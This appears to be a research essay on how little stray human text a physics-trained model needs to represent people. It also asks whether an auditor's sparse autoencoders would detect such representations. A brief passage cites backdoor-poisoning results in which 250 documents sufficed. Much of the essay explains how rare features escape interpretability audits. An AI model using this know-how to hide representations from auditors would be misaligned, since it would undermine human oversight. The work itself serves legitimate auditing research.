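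The theory fits language less well. Loss on most tokens drops at several model sizes instead of just one, and Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces. They add that larger networks learn more efficiently, which would make τ smaller for them, and that some quanta may depend on others.

Dependence between features matters a great deal for human data. Suppose a feature for annoyance improves one prediction in every 1,000 forum tokens. A dose of 300,000 human tokens then gives the model 300 chances to learn it, compared with tens of thousands for common English spellings. If the corpus contains no other text, the model must also learn those spellings, the words and some grammar from the same posts before the annoyance feature becomes useful. So there is probably no single threshold for learning about people. As the dose rises,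 a model would first represent text, then English, and only later what users want. Experiments that add rare material to an ordinary language model probably underestimate the dose a physics model would need, because the language model has already learned to represent text and English. Pretraining runs that vary the mixing ratio of two kinds of data test the cutoff more directly.

### The same cutoff in a dictionary

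Now suppose the model has formed some features for people, and the auditor trains an SAE with N latents on its activations. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how the latents should divide among the features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles. The second assumption contradicts superposition, and they accept it for convenience. The total loss is then a sum over features:

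minimise Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is how often feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on that feature when it is present.

The simplest features are either present at a fixed strength or absent. Without a latent, such a feature adds 1 to the loss each time it appears. With one latent, the reconstruction is perfect, and the only loss is the penalty λ for using the latent, which is below 1. A second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. The first latent therefore reduces the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), which is largest for the most frequent feature. The best dictionary gives one latent to each of the N most frequent features. This agrees with measurements on a large language model, where dictionaries acquired latents for concepts roughly in order of frequency.

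As an invented example, suppose the i-th most common feature is present on a fraction i^−1.5 of tokens. An auditor's dictionary with 16,000 latents would capture features as rare as one token in 2 million. Suppose also that human posts are 0.002% of the text and that a feature for people is present on 1% of human tokens. That feature appears on one token in 5 million, so the dictionary misses it.

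But these are frequencies in the text that the auditor runs through the model, which can have a different mix from the pretraining corpus. If human posts make up 10% of the auditor's text, the same feature is present on one token in 1,000, far above the cutoff. So a dictionary's size does not by itself set a minimum pretraining dose. A dictionary trained on the richer mix will also use some latents for text that is merely unfamiliar, so the zero-dose models need dictionaries trained on the same mix.

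### When common features take most of the latents

Some features have more than one dimension. The direction of a flow, for instance, could be represented as a point on a circle in activation space. Two or three latents can reconstruct such a circle crudely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that their SAEs could lower the loss slightly by adding latents that each covered a shorter arc, and the gains continued until there were dozens of latents. They call this tiling. Latents that tile a common feature aren't available to represent rarer ones.

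To see how bad this can become, suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β, where a small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so pᵢ × nᵢ^−(1+β) must be equal for all features that have latents. With frequencies pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), this gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1, and latents are spread widely enough that the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, γ is above 1, and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite. The most common features then take up a fixed fraction of the latents however large the dictionary gets, and the rarest feature to receive a latent has a rank proportional to N^(1/γ).

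| | β > α | β < α (tiling) |
|---|---|---|
| Features found | ∝ N | ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Frequency of the rarest one | ∝ N^−(1+α) | ∝ N^−(1+β) |
| Ten times the latents, α = 0.5 | 10 times the features, cutoff 32 times lower | with β = 0.05: 5 times the features, cutoff 11 times lower |

A single feature whose loss falls slowly can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath gave only the most common feature a slowly falling loss and made all the others simple. With β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the most common one.

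They leave open whether this happens in practice. In SAEs trained on the surfaces of high-dimensional spheres, β was about 0.05, low enough for severe tiling. When the feature's strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, and tiling did not occur. Their estimates of α are less helpful because they conflict with their own formula. In published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, latent frequencies fell with rank at exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the formula sets the exponent equal to 1 + α, which would make α negative and tiling impossible.

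Tiling is plausible in a physics model because much of its data consists of continuous quantities such as angles, phases and positions. But speeds and amplitudes also vary, which makes tiling less likely. The auditor can check for tiling by looking for latents that point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. Few latents did so in the Gemma dictionaries. A larger fraction did in a dictionary for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network whose inputs are more like snapshots of a flow than text is, although those latents may have been duplicates.

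### The recovery principle

The allocation argument assumes that latents match features one to one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a version without that assumption. They suppose that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed set. Under their recovery principle, a dictionary with m latents recovers every atomic feature whose frequency satisfies

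pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all features ranked below the m-th, and C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary recovers a feature if one of its latents points in nearly the same direction and turns on for nearly the same inputs. The proof needs several conditions:

- Every input contains exactly K features, and the dictionary uses at most K latents to describe it.
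- The feature directions are distinct enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same activation.
- When one feature is present, any other given feature is absent at least some minimum fraction of the time.
- The strengths of the features present vary over their whole range, with no combination far too rare or too common.
- The dictionary's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible.

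Peng and colleagues describe the guarantee as fairly weak. With the invented frequencies used above, T(131,072) is about 0.0055. Even if C were 1, the theorem would cover only features present on at least one token in 180, the 32 most common. The allocation argument puts the cutoff for the same dictionary at one token in 47 million. Peng and colleagues' simulated dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem guarantees, so the real cutoff probably lies between these figures. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also uses synthetic data to measure a similar gap, between the features that sparse coding could recover in principle and those that SAEs do recover.

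On real data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each of two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually almost zero.

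This is good evidence that SAEs find some features that don't depend on the size of the dictionary or the choice of text. It is weaker evidence about rare features, because more common features were more likely to persist, and features from a trace of human data would probably be among the less common ones. The theory also predicts matches only for features that are common in both collections of text, so an auditor who trains one dictionary on physics and another on forum posts should not expect their features for people to match. Both embedding models had learned from vast amounts of human text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside a model as a next step.

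### Why features for people are a hard case

Features for people fail the third condition because some imply others. "A person is asking for help" implies "a person is present", so the second feature occurs whenever the first does. Peng and colleagues proved another version of their theorem for simple hierarchies, in which a general feature always occurs with exactly one of two specific ones. This version requires three latents for each family of features and guarantees only that the latents turn on for the right inputs, without determining their directions.

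With fewer latents, the general feature can disappear. Suppose the specific features are people asking for help and people giving thanks. A single latent would turn on for both. With two latents, the best solution is one for each specific feature and none for people in general. With three, the general latent returns. Peng and colleagues saw this happen with words beginning with "a". The best single latent for these words got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip went away when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents per input as the largest. An auditor with a medium-sized dictionary might therefore find latents for greetings and complaints and wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of people.

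Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, even without a strict hierarchy, because reconstructing two features badly can give a lower loss than reconstructing one well. In their simplest case, a second feature appeared in 20% of the inputs that contained the first and nowhere else. The SAE's only latent pointed mostly along the first feature, with a component about a quarter as large along the second. In SAEs for two small language models, the mixing was worst at 4,096 latents and below, and it was still measurable at 65,536. When two features tended to avoid each other, the latent for the first picked up a negative component of the second. Physics latents might therefore contain a small negative component of features that represent people, though it would be tiny for a very rare feature.

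The problem is worse when two features always occur together in the activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method that learns only by reconstructing the activations can then separate the two without further assumptions. The stray support forum is such a case, because people, English and the forum's format occur there only together.

The auditor can break some of these links by choosing the dictionary's training text. For example, English error messages contain no people, and letters or interview transcripts contain people without the forum's format. This works only if the model represents the features separately, because a dictionary cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the activations. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that always appeared together, and when capacity was limited, the networks kept only the sum of each pair.

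Rarity helps here, since only common pairs of features merged, and pairs present in 5% of inputs or fewer kept separate directions. But the strengths of the two features varied independently in those experiments, so keeping them apart still lowered the loss. In a single forum, the format and the presence of a person hardly vary independently, so pretraining gives the model little basis for distinguishing them. To measure a threshold for detecting people rather than one forum, the experimenters would have to spread the same amount of human data over several formats.

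## Pretraining evidence on how much data a model needs to form a representation

According to the capacity argument, a model will ignore material below some frequency, and this cutoff is lower for larger models. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by pretraining language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each person had a name and five random attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject of study and employer. Since the attributes were random, a model could seldom get them right without learning them from the biographies.

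Each time a biography appeared in training, the researchers shuffled its five sentences and chose a new wording for each from a set of templates. They tested the model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

### An abrupt change with share and size

In the main series, models with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, and only the share of biographies varied. The 320,000 biographies were about 100 tokens each, so each one appeared many times in training. The accuracies are averages over three seeds.

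| Share of biographies | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

At shares of 30% and above, the standard deviation between seeds was about 3 percentage points, much smaller than the jump. Accuracy rose even more abruptly in models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn. It was near zero at shares up to 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%.

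Gu and colleagues also held the share of biographies constant and varied the model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was smaller when the share of biographies was larger.

The threshold near 30% is the share of all 320,000 biographies together. At that share, each biography made up about a millionth of the data and appeared roughly once every 107 million tokens. For an auditor worried about a support forum that made up 0.002% of a corpus, this per-biography frequency is more useful than the combined share, because the model has to learn each person's attributes separately.

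### Why the facts arrive together

Gu and colleagues explain the abruptness by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. The model has a limited capacity of M bits, and training should fill it with whatever lowers the average loss most. Let r be the share of biographies, p the frequency of one fact within the biographies, and F(M) the lowest loss on web text that a model of capacity M could reach. An extra bit used for web text lowers the total loss by (1 − r) × −F′(M), where F′ is the slope of F. If the model instead uses that bit to store part of a fact, it saves one bit of loss whenever the fact comes up, so the total loss falls by r × p. Facts are therefore worth storing only when

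r × p > (1 − r) × −F′(M)

All the biographies were equally common, so all their facts passed this test at nearly the same share. The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. If the loss on web text follows a power law, F(M) = C + A × M^−α, the threshold frequency of a single fact in the whole mixture is

f ∝ M^−(1+α)

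The exponent relating the frequency threshold to model size is the same as in the quantization model. To measure it, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of different frequencies, which together made up 1% of the training data. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they predicted from the loss on web text. Ten times the parameters would lower the threshold by a factor of 14 at the measured exponent and 19 at the predicted one.

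A similar power law held in finished models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, tested with questions about facts from Wikidata. This is weaker support because how common each fact was had to be estimated from the number of people who read the related Wikipedia article. The exponent also differed between families.

A physics auditor cannot reuse these thresholds directly, because F depends on the bulk of the training data. If a model has learned nearly everything it can from its simulations, extra capacity would barely improve its predictions of them, and it should learn rare human data readily. If the simulations are turbulent flows that a larger model would keep predicting better, more of the capacity would go to physics and the threshold for human data would be higher. The change may also be less sharp, since Gu and colleagues expect a smoother rise on mixed real-world data,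 where facts that differ in frequency and difficulty pass their thresholds at different points. A support forum is mixed in this way, so its response curve could be gradual even if each fact has a sharp threshold.

### When the share matters and when the count does

Accuracy does not depend only on the number of appearances. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, longer training did not make up for a small share. At a share of 20%, they trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy remained near zero. At a share of 30%, accuracy reached 7.3% after about 300 appearances.

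This seems to contradict the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean data around them. The difference is probably capacity. A backdoor uses very little, but the biography experiment left the small model about 220 parameters per person, even if it learned nothing from the web. That model also trained on more than 450 tokens per parameter, over 20 times the usual amount. The share should matter when a model has so much data relative to its capacity.

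At shares above 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the share, as one would expect if the model needed a fixed number of appearances. As the share fell below 40%, the training needed grew much faster. At a share of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

The physics model in the dose experiment, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, has far more capacity per token. For such a model, the number of appearances is more likely to be the limit than the share, although the biography experiments don't establish this. Gu and colleagues did find abrupt changes in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but those models trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, so they were very unlikely to have reached capacity. Raising the share in these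 runs also raised the number of appearances, so either could have caused the change.

A further experiment shows why the total amount of data can be misleading. Gu and colleagues removed some of the biographies from the 410-million-parameter model's training data, which made each remaining one more frequent without increasing their combined share. Keeping a quarter of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 24%, and keeping 56% raised it to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography's frequency was below the threshold and accuracy was near zero. Similarly, 300,000 tokens of forum posts about three developers will teach a model more about each developer than 300,000 tokens of posts about three hundred developers.

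### Counting what finished models trained on

These experiments measured what models could recall, and an interpretability tool needs a representation that it can find. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for one particular kind in three finished models. Their method concerns facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let s be a middle-layer activation for the subject and o the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the object. A linear relational embedding is an approximation of everything the model does in between:

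o ≈ Ws + b

The same matrix W and vector b must work for every musician and instrument. The researchers calculated them from eight examples of the relation by averaging how o changed in response to small changes in s. They then used the approximation to edit the subject's activation, trying to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The causality score is the proportion of such edits that succeed. A high score means that the model handles the relation almost linearly and the researchers have found a representation it uses.

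The study covered 25 factual relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects. It tested OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues searched the training sequences, about 2 trillion tokens, and counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same sequence. They did this at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Before counting, they left out one relation because "Antarctica" was the answer to 74% of its questions.

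The average number of subject–object co-occurrences for a relation correlated with its causality score at 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 for subject counts alone and 0.59 for object counts alone. Average causality scores were above 0.9 once the subject–object pairs in a relation co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

These thresholds appear to depend on the number of co-occurrences rather than their share of the training data. Relations generally scored high at the checkpoint where they reached the threshold, whether that came early in training or, for rarer relations, much later. One thousand co-occurrences amount to one per 41 million tokens at the first checkpoint and one per 2 billion at the last, a nearly fiftyfold difference in share. However, Merullo and colleagues did not control these frequencies, and common relations differ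 from rare ones in other ways. They draw no causal conclusions, because that would have required pretraining new models on altered data.

They also caution that three models cannot settle how size affects the threshold. OLMo-7B needed a quarter of the co-occurrences that OLMo-1B did, whereas the biography exponent predicts about a ninth. But GPT-J, nearly as large as OLMo-7B, needed twice as many, so differences unrelated to size could account for much of the gap. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) also suggests that larger models learn more from a leak. They improved more after the same number of updates on leaked examples, though this was in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

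Some relations had a representation below the threshold, and the model could produce some facts without one. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, although the causality score was 44%. An auditor relying on linear methods could therefore miss something the model can already do. In other cases the representation came first. For foods and their countries of origin, one checkpoint had a causality score of 65% and an accuracy of 42%.

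### Estimating the dose from the representation

An auditor would like to use a model's activations to work out what it trained on. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression that uses the quality of the linear representation and the probability the model gives to the right answer to predict how often a term appeared in the training data. They tested it on relations they had not used to fit it.

For OLMo-7B, about 70% of the predictions of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count. When the regression was fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, 65% were within that range, compared with 42% using the model's answer probabilities and 31% for always guessing the average. The regression was less accurate when fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, at 49% compared with 41% for both alternatives. Predictions of how often a subject and object appeared together were barely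 more accurate than guessing the average.

Individual estimates varied a great deal. The regression predicted 59 mentions of Will Smith's mother, and the true number was 48. Princess Diana had 27,094 mentions, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the researchers measured the representation with Prince William as the subject and 131 when they used Prince Harry.

With an error of a factor of ten in either direction, a real dose of 300,000 tokens could be estimated as anything from 30,000 to 3 million. That might still help an auditor distinguish a few stray posts from a whole archive. It would not help much in determining whether the dose was zero, because Merullo and colleagues fitted the regression only to terms that appeared in the data. They have no equivalent of the zero-dose models, which would show how often the regression produces a false positive when there was no human data.

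### Contamination nobody planned

Data that enters a corpus by accident is closer in quantity to what an auditor would be looking for, though it is less controlled than data added in an experiment. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) estimated that the "English" training corpora of several older language models each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages, always less than 1% of the total. The most common foreign language made up 0.01% of the data for BERT, 0.05% for T5 and 0.15% for RoBERTa.

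These small amounts were enough to make the models somewhat useful in other languages. When the researchers trained small classifiers on the models' activations to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, T5 did better in German and Portuguese than a version of BERT trained deliberately on many languages. RoBERTa's performance on this task had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 with the amount of text in each language. The correlation was about half as strong for BERT and 0.13 for T5, partly because both models replaced many characters from non-Latin scripts with a placeholder for unknown input.

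The comparison between RoBERTa and T5 is relevant to the choice between share and count. T5's corpus contained more foreign text in total, but foreign text made up a larger share of RoBERTa's (0.78% against 0.22%), and RoBERTa did better on average. The placeholder problem could explain that result too. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain any model on text they had verified as English, so they had no zero-dose model. Some of the ability could have come from names and word roots that languages share.

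The foreign text was often mixed into English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in English pages. The equivalent in a physics corpus would be comments in simulation code, which would remain if a filter only kept or removed whole files.

Vintage language models have the same problem with dates. Levine and colleagues mention wrongly dated documents and old books with introductions or footnotes added later. When Luo and colleagues tested the conversational version of talkie, it gave correct information beyond the wording of the question for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The base version, which had the same pretraining, did so for only 8.8% and 0.3%. Conversational training may have made talkie better at expressing what it had learned, including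 from leaked text. Some of the later knowledge could also have come from the conversational training itself, because the developers used chats with Claude, a present-day model.

Neither vintage project has measured how much later text got into its corpus. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers to particular volumes but could not find the source of another, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. These cases show that a model can learn to state facts from a leak too small for its developers to notice, but they cannot show how small, because the amount of leaked text is unknown.

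### What a filter's misses still teach

Filtering experiments can establish how much of the target data a model saw, because the researchers control what gets through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 million to 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English, with Spanish translations as the material to remove. They left in a chosen percentage of the Spanish to imitate an imperfect filter. The largest model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when even a small part of the Spanish was left in.

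They also added increasing amounts of Spanish to the full set of English stories and measured the loss on Spanish at each amount. The resulting curve is similar to the response curve in the dose experiment, with loss as the measure. It let them convert any other model's loss on Spanish into the number of Spanish tokens that would produce the same loss in ordinary training.

They used the curve to test an alternative to filtering that they call selective gradient masking. The developers set aside a small part of the network, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each block. Text that the classifier identifies as Spanish can change only that part, and the developers set that part to zero after training. Spanish that the classifier misses can change the whole network, but it mostly changes the part that already specialises in Spanish, so most of what the model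 learned from it is removed too.

When 20% of the Spanish data was unlabelled, the largest model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, its loss on Spanish was what ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would have given. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of the second number to the first "leakage", which is about 0.007 here. With an ordinary filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because every token the filter misses has its full effect. When the classifier missed up to 40% of the Spanish, masking gave leakage between 0.005 and 0.02 in the largest model and higher values in smaller models.

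The same amount of missed human data can have very different effects depending on how the developers trained the model. An auditor who calibrated a tool on ordinary reference models would set its threshold far too low for a model trained with masking. The Spanish curve would also be misleading for a physics model. The Spanish stories were translations, so a model that had learned the English ones already represented the characters and events and mainly had to learn new words for them. A physics simulation contains nothing that corresponds to a forum post in this way.

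In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia from learning biology. The model was better at biology when they removed only the biology articles than when they also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment, so it had learned some biology from these related articles. The difference was modest. The model with the narrower filter needed 85 million tokens of biology in later training to match an unfiltered model on biology, and the one with the wider filter needed 92 million.

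Passages scattered through other documents seem to have mattered more when Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, performed as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they instead removed individual medical tokens wherever a classifier found them, it matched an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. Much of the difference probably comes from medical passages in documents that were mostly about something else. For the physics corpus, this suggests that cleaning up code comments and textbook examples could matter as much as finding the forum.

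The models Rathi and Radford trained on filtered data could still distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as models trained on unfiltered data, but they had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were mainly recognising text unlike their training data. A physics model trained on no human data might distinguish forum posts from simulations for the same reason, so this ability alone is poor evidence of contamination.

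### Named people and people in general

Most of these thresholds concern facts about particular things. Learning where Gracie Tessa Howell was born does not help a model learn where anyone else was born, so each such fact has to appear often enough in the data for the model to learn it. The auditor is more interested in whether the model has a general representation of people, which almost every post in a forum could contribute to, whoever wrote it.

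The stray support forum shows how much the two can differ. Its 2 million tokens make up about 1,200 posts, at 1,680 tokens per post. Even if a developer and a program appeared together in every post, they would co-occur only 1,200 times, well short of the 4,000 that OLMo-1B needed for a linear representation of a relation. Yet all 1,200 posts have an author who wants something, and many of them ask a question or thank somebody. If a general feature needed about as many examples as a pair of names, the forum could supply them several times over.

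Merullo and colleagues encountered this difference when they tested eight commonsense relations, for which the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42. One of the relations linked tasks to types of people, and they point out that counting "researching history" alongside "historian" may not capture every passage that defines what a historian is. There is also no good way yet to count the passages from which a model learns what a person is.

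General skills can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues mixed examples of calculating the slope of a line into web text, with new random coordinates each time, and accuracy again rose abruptly with the share of examples and with model size. Every example reinforces the same procedure, as every post might reinforce a representation of people. Foreign languages are another partial analogy, since every French sentence helps a model learn French.

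At a dose of 300,000 human tokens in 20 billion (1.5×10⁻⁵), a feature that improves one prediction in every 1,000 human tokens is useful about once in 67 million tokens. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when each came up about once in 107 million tokens. This rough comparison, based on the knapsack calculation, suggests that even a fairly specialised feature for people could be worth learning at this dose. But a feature like "this user is annoyed" probably takes more capacity to store than a city of birth and improves each prediction less.

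All of these models also had plenty of other human text to learn from, whereas a physics model would have to learn to read from the forum posts alone. An ordinary language model therefore probably needs less data to form a general representation of people than the thresholds for named entities, but a model trained on simulations could need more.

The dose experiment could measure this handicap by training extra models on the same doses of forum posts plus a large amount of English text with no people in it, such as automatic error messages. If these models represent people at a lower dose than the others, then a physics model needs much of the forum data just to learn English.

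## Which rare concepts sparse autoencoders recover as dictionaries grow

A model may have learned something about people from stray forum posts and still pass an audit because the auditor's sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no latent for it. How rare a concept an SAE can recover depends on its dictionary size, its sparsity method and the text it is trained on.

An SAE turns an activation x into a longer list of latent values f, then uses them to reconstruct x:

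f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the corresponding entry of f is that latent's strength on this token. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of offsets so that x̂ is close to x even though most entries of f are zero. There are several ways to keep them at zero:

- An L1 penalty adds the latent values to the loss, which becomes |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ if every column of W_dec has length 1. A larger λ turns off more latents, but it also makes the remaining values too small.
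- TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. With k = 64 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 64,000 largest values, so some tokens use more than 64 latents and others fewer.

Researchers call latents that stop activating during training "dead". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. A working latent for a feature that appears on one token in 5 million has about a 14% chance of being counted as dead by this test, so an auditor interested in rare features should test for dead latents on text that contains plenty of human data.

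### A rule linking frequency to dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues used an L1 penalty to train three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. The proportion of dead features rose with dictionary size.

| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

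To see which concepts had latents, the researchers picked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept was a single word with few other common meanings, and some were far more common than others. The researchers gave the model a prompt containing the concept and noted the five latents most active on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. For Richard Feynman, a latent for mid-20th-century physicists would not have counted, but one for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would have barely counted.

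Common concepts nearly always had a latent, while the rarest ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little rarer than one token in 12 million. The threshold was similar in all four categories, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided once the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have a 50% chance of getting one.

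The allocation argument gives a similar rule if concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/n. The rarest of the N concepts in the dictionary then has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law only as a speculative explanation.

A model can know things for which the dictionary has no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Several latents can also describe a concept together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

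This was an early result from one model and one type of SAE, and the frequencies were rough. The researchers counted each name by searching for it with a space on either side, so the count for the element lead also included the verb. Words are also easier to count than most things a model might learn about people, such as whether someone wants help.

### Artificial data with known features

A stricter test uses artificial activations built from features that the researchers chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each input contained about 20 features, and individual features appeared in anywhere from one input in 16 to one in 316,000. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature.

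All four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a good reconstruction. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three types, including BatchTopK, recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If the frequency cutoff were one over the number of latents here too, about 54% of the features would have been common enough to recover. If each SAE recovered exactly the most common features, the cutoff was about one input in 1,100 for TopK and about one in 35 for the others.

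TopK's advantage did not hold up in a larger test, so it may not always be the best choice for an auditor. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used activations of 768 numbers and increased the number of features and latents together. When all features were equally common, TopK and L1 dictionaries both did well with 3,072 features. With 6,144, the average similarity between the true directions and the matching latents was 0.81 for TopK and 0.97 for L1. With 12,288, it fell to 0.18 for TopK and 0.37 for L1. Recovery also fell sharply as the frequencies became more uneven.

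The result shows that the number of live latents alone cannot predict what a dictionary will contain. It doesn't show that adding latents makes an SAE worse, because these dictionaries grew only because there were more features to find. SAEs miss features partly because they compute all their latent values in a single step, which is fast but often gives a poor combination. Choi and colleagues searched for a good sparse combination for each activation separately, and recovered nearly all the features in all 16 of their artificial settings. Training with this search takes more computation, and on real activations they tested it only with fairly small models.

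Rare features may get an even smaller share of latents than their frequency suggests. In *Position* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues divided 800 artificial features into ten groups of different frequencies and trained dictionaries with only 80 latents. The number of latents that matched a group's features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times rarer than another would get about 1/25 as many latents. If features for people form such a rare group, a dictionary trained on the physics corpus would probably have almost no latents for them.

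### Training the dictionary on more human text

The frequency in Templeton and colleagues' rule could be a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the dictionary's. The researchers could not tell which mattered, because they trained the dictionaries on a mixture very similar to the model's pretraining data. If the limit comes from the model's data, rare concepts lack latents because the model barely represents them, and a better dictionary would not help. If it comes from the dictionary's data, an auditor can lower it by adding human text to that data.

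The model knew all the London boroughs, which hints that the dictionary is at least part of the problem. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, provide better evidence because they changed the dictionary's data without changing the model. They started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched a large collection of web text for similar passages, which came to 13.9 million tokens. They then trained an ordinary SAE for Gemma-2b, a Google language model, further on those passages. This specialised SAE had latents related to more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE trained further on the whole collection. It also preserved the model's predictions on physics text better for the same number of active latents.

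The rare subject in the auditor's case is people, rather than physics as in Muhamed and colleagues' experiment. The table applies the frequency rule to the earlier example, in which the auditor raises the share of human posts in the dictionary's text from 0.002% to 10%.

| Feature is present on | Live latents needed with 0.002% human text | With 10% human text |
|---|---|---|
| every human token | 50,000 | 10 |
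| 1 human token in 100 | 5 million | 1,000 |
| 1 human token in 1,000 | 50 million | 10,000 |

The figures are rough, and a dictionary with ten latents is impractical, but they show that oversampling human text can help more than making the dictionary a thousand times larger. Oversampling also supplies more examples. A feature active on 1% of human tokens appears about 100 times in 500 million tokens at the original mix, and about 500,000 times when 10% of the text is human.

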